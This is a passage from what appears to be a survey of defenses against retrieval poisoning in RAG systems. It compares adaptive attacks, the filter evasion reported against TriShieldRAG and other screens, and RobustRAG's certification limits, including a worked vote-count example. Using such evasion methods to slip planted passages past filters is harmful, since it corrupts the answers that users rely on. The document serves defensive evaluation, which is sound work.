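In the survey by Liu and colleagues, published in October 2026, coders rated 118 papers on the quality of their adaptive or robustness tests, and 48 (41%) received the best rating. The share was 51% among the 47 papers on poisoning, planted instructions and tracing answers to their sources, and about a third among the rest, most of which concern privacy, access or copyright. Because the rating covers robustness tests in general, a paper could score well without testing an attacker who knew the defense. Only 11 of the 118 papers included an attacker who could ask several questions and adjust each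 one to the previous answers.

An adaptive test can also be too easy. The filter by Cheng and colleagues did well in its own adaptive tests but poorly in a later test in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, which removed one easily detected feature from PoisonedRAG's passages. Only 3 of the 21 defense evaluations reviewed in that paper included a test of this kind. The paper's own trained filter let through 97.7% of the malicious documents when the attacker knew how it worked.

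### What layers can still contribute

A defense that an informed attacker can evade is still useful against attackers who reuse published passages unchanged. TriShieldRAG reduced their success rate from 79% to 1% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 10% on HotpotQA.

Evasion can also make an attack less effective. On the undefended system, the formatting change lowered the success rate on Natural Questions from 79% to 56%, although the paper says the change has no downside for the attacker. An attacker choosing between the two versions would use the original against an undefended system and the adapted one against TriShieldRAG. The defense therefore reduced the attacker's best success rate from 79% to 62% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 85% on HotpotQA.

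However, this benefit came from the document screen. Used alone, the screen would have forced the same change and left the adapted attack at about 56% on Natural Questions. The screen also needs no extra model calls, while the answer check needs three per question, or up to six when the models disagree.

Other filters are harder to evade. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) tested adaptive attacks on a filter that examines how much attention the model gives each passage. The attacks succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% at most, less often than attacks on an undefended system. They were also slow because the attacker had to optimize each passage over many steps.

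Layers may be more useful when an early one reduces the number of malicious passages that reach a later one. The TriShieldRAG paper suggests limiting how many retrieved passages can come from one source, and checking provenance before calculating consistency. Both changes could keep the poison fraction below the inversion threshold, but neither has been tested.

A filter could similarly help a system meet the conditions of RobustRAG's certificate, which covers at most k' malicious passages. Suppose three of ten retrieved passages are malicious. Of the seven benign ones, five yield the answer "Sam Altman" and two yield "Mira Murati". Certification requires a lead of more than k' = 3 votes, so Altman's lead of three is not enough. If a filter removes two of the malicious passages, k' falls to 1 and the answer can be certified. But if the filter also removes two of the passages that support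 Altman, his lead falls to one vote, which is again too small.

The combined guarantee would depend on the filter keeping the number of malicious passages within the limit. The certificate does not cover an attacker who gets all three past the filter.

The type of filter also affects whether RobustRAG's proof still applies. The proof assumes that an attacker can push benign passages out of the results only by taking their places. A similarity filter violates this assumption because it compares passages with one another, so planted text can affect which benign passages it removes. A filter that judges each passage separately against a fixed threshold avoids this problem.
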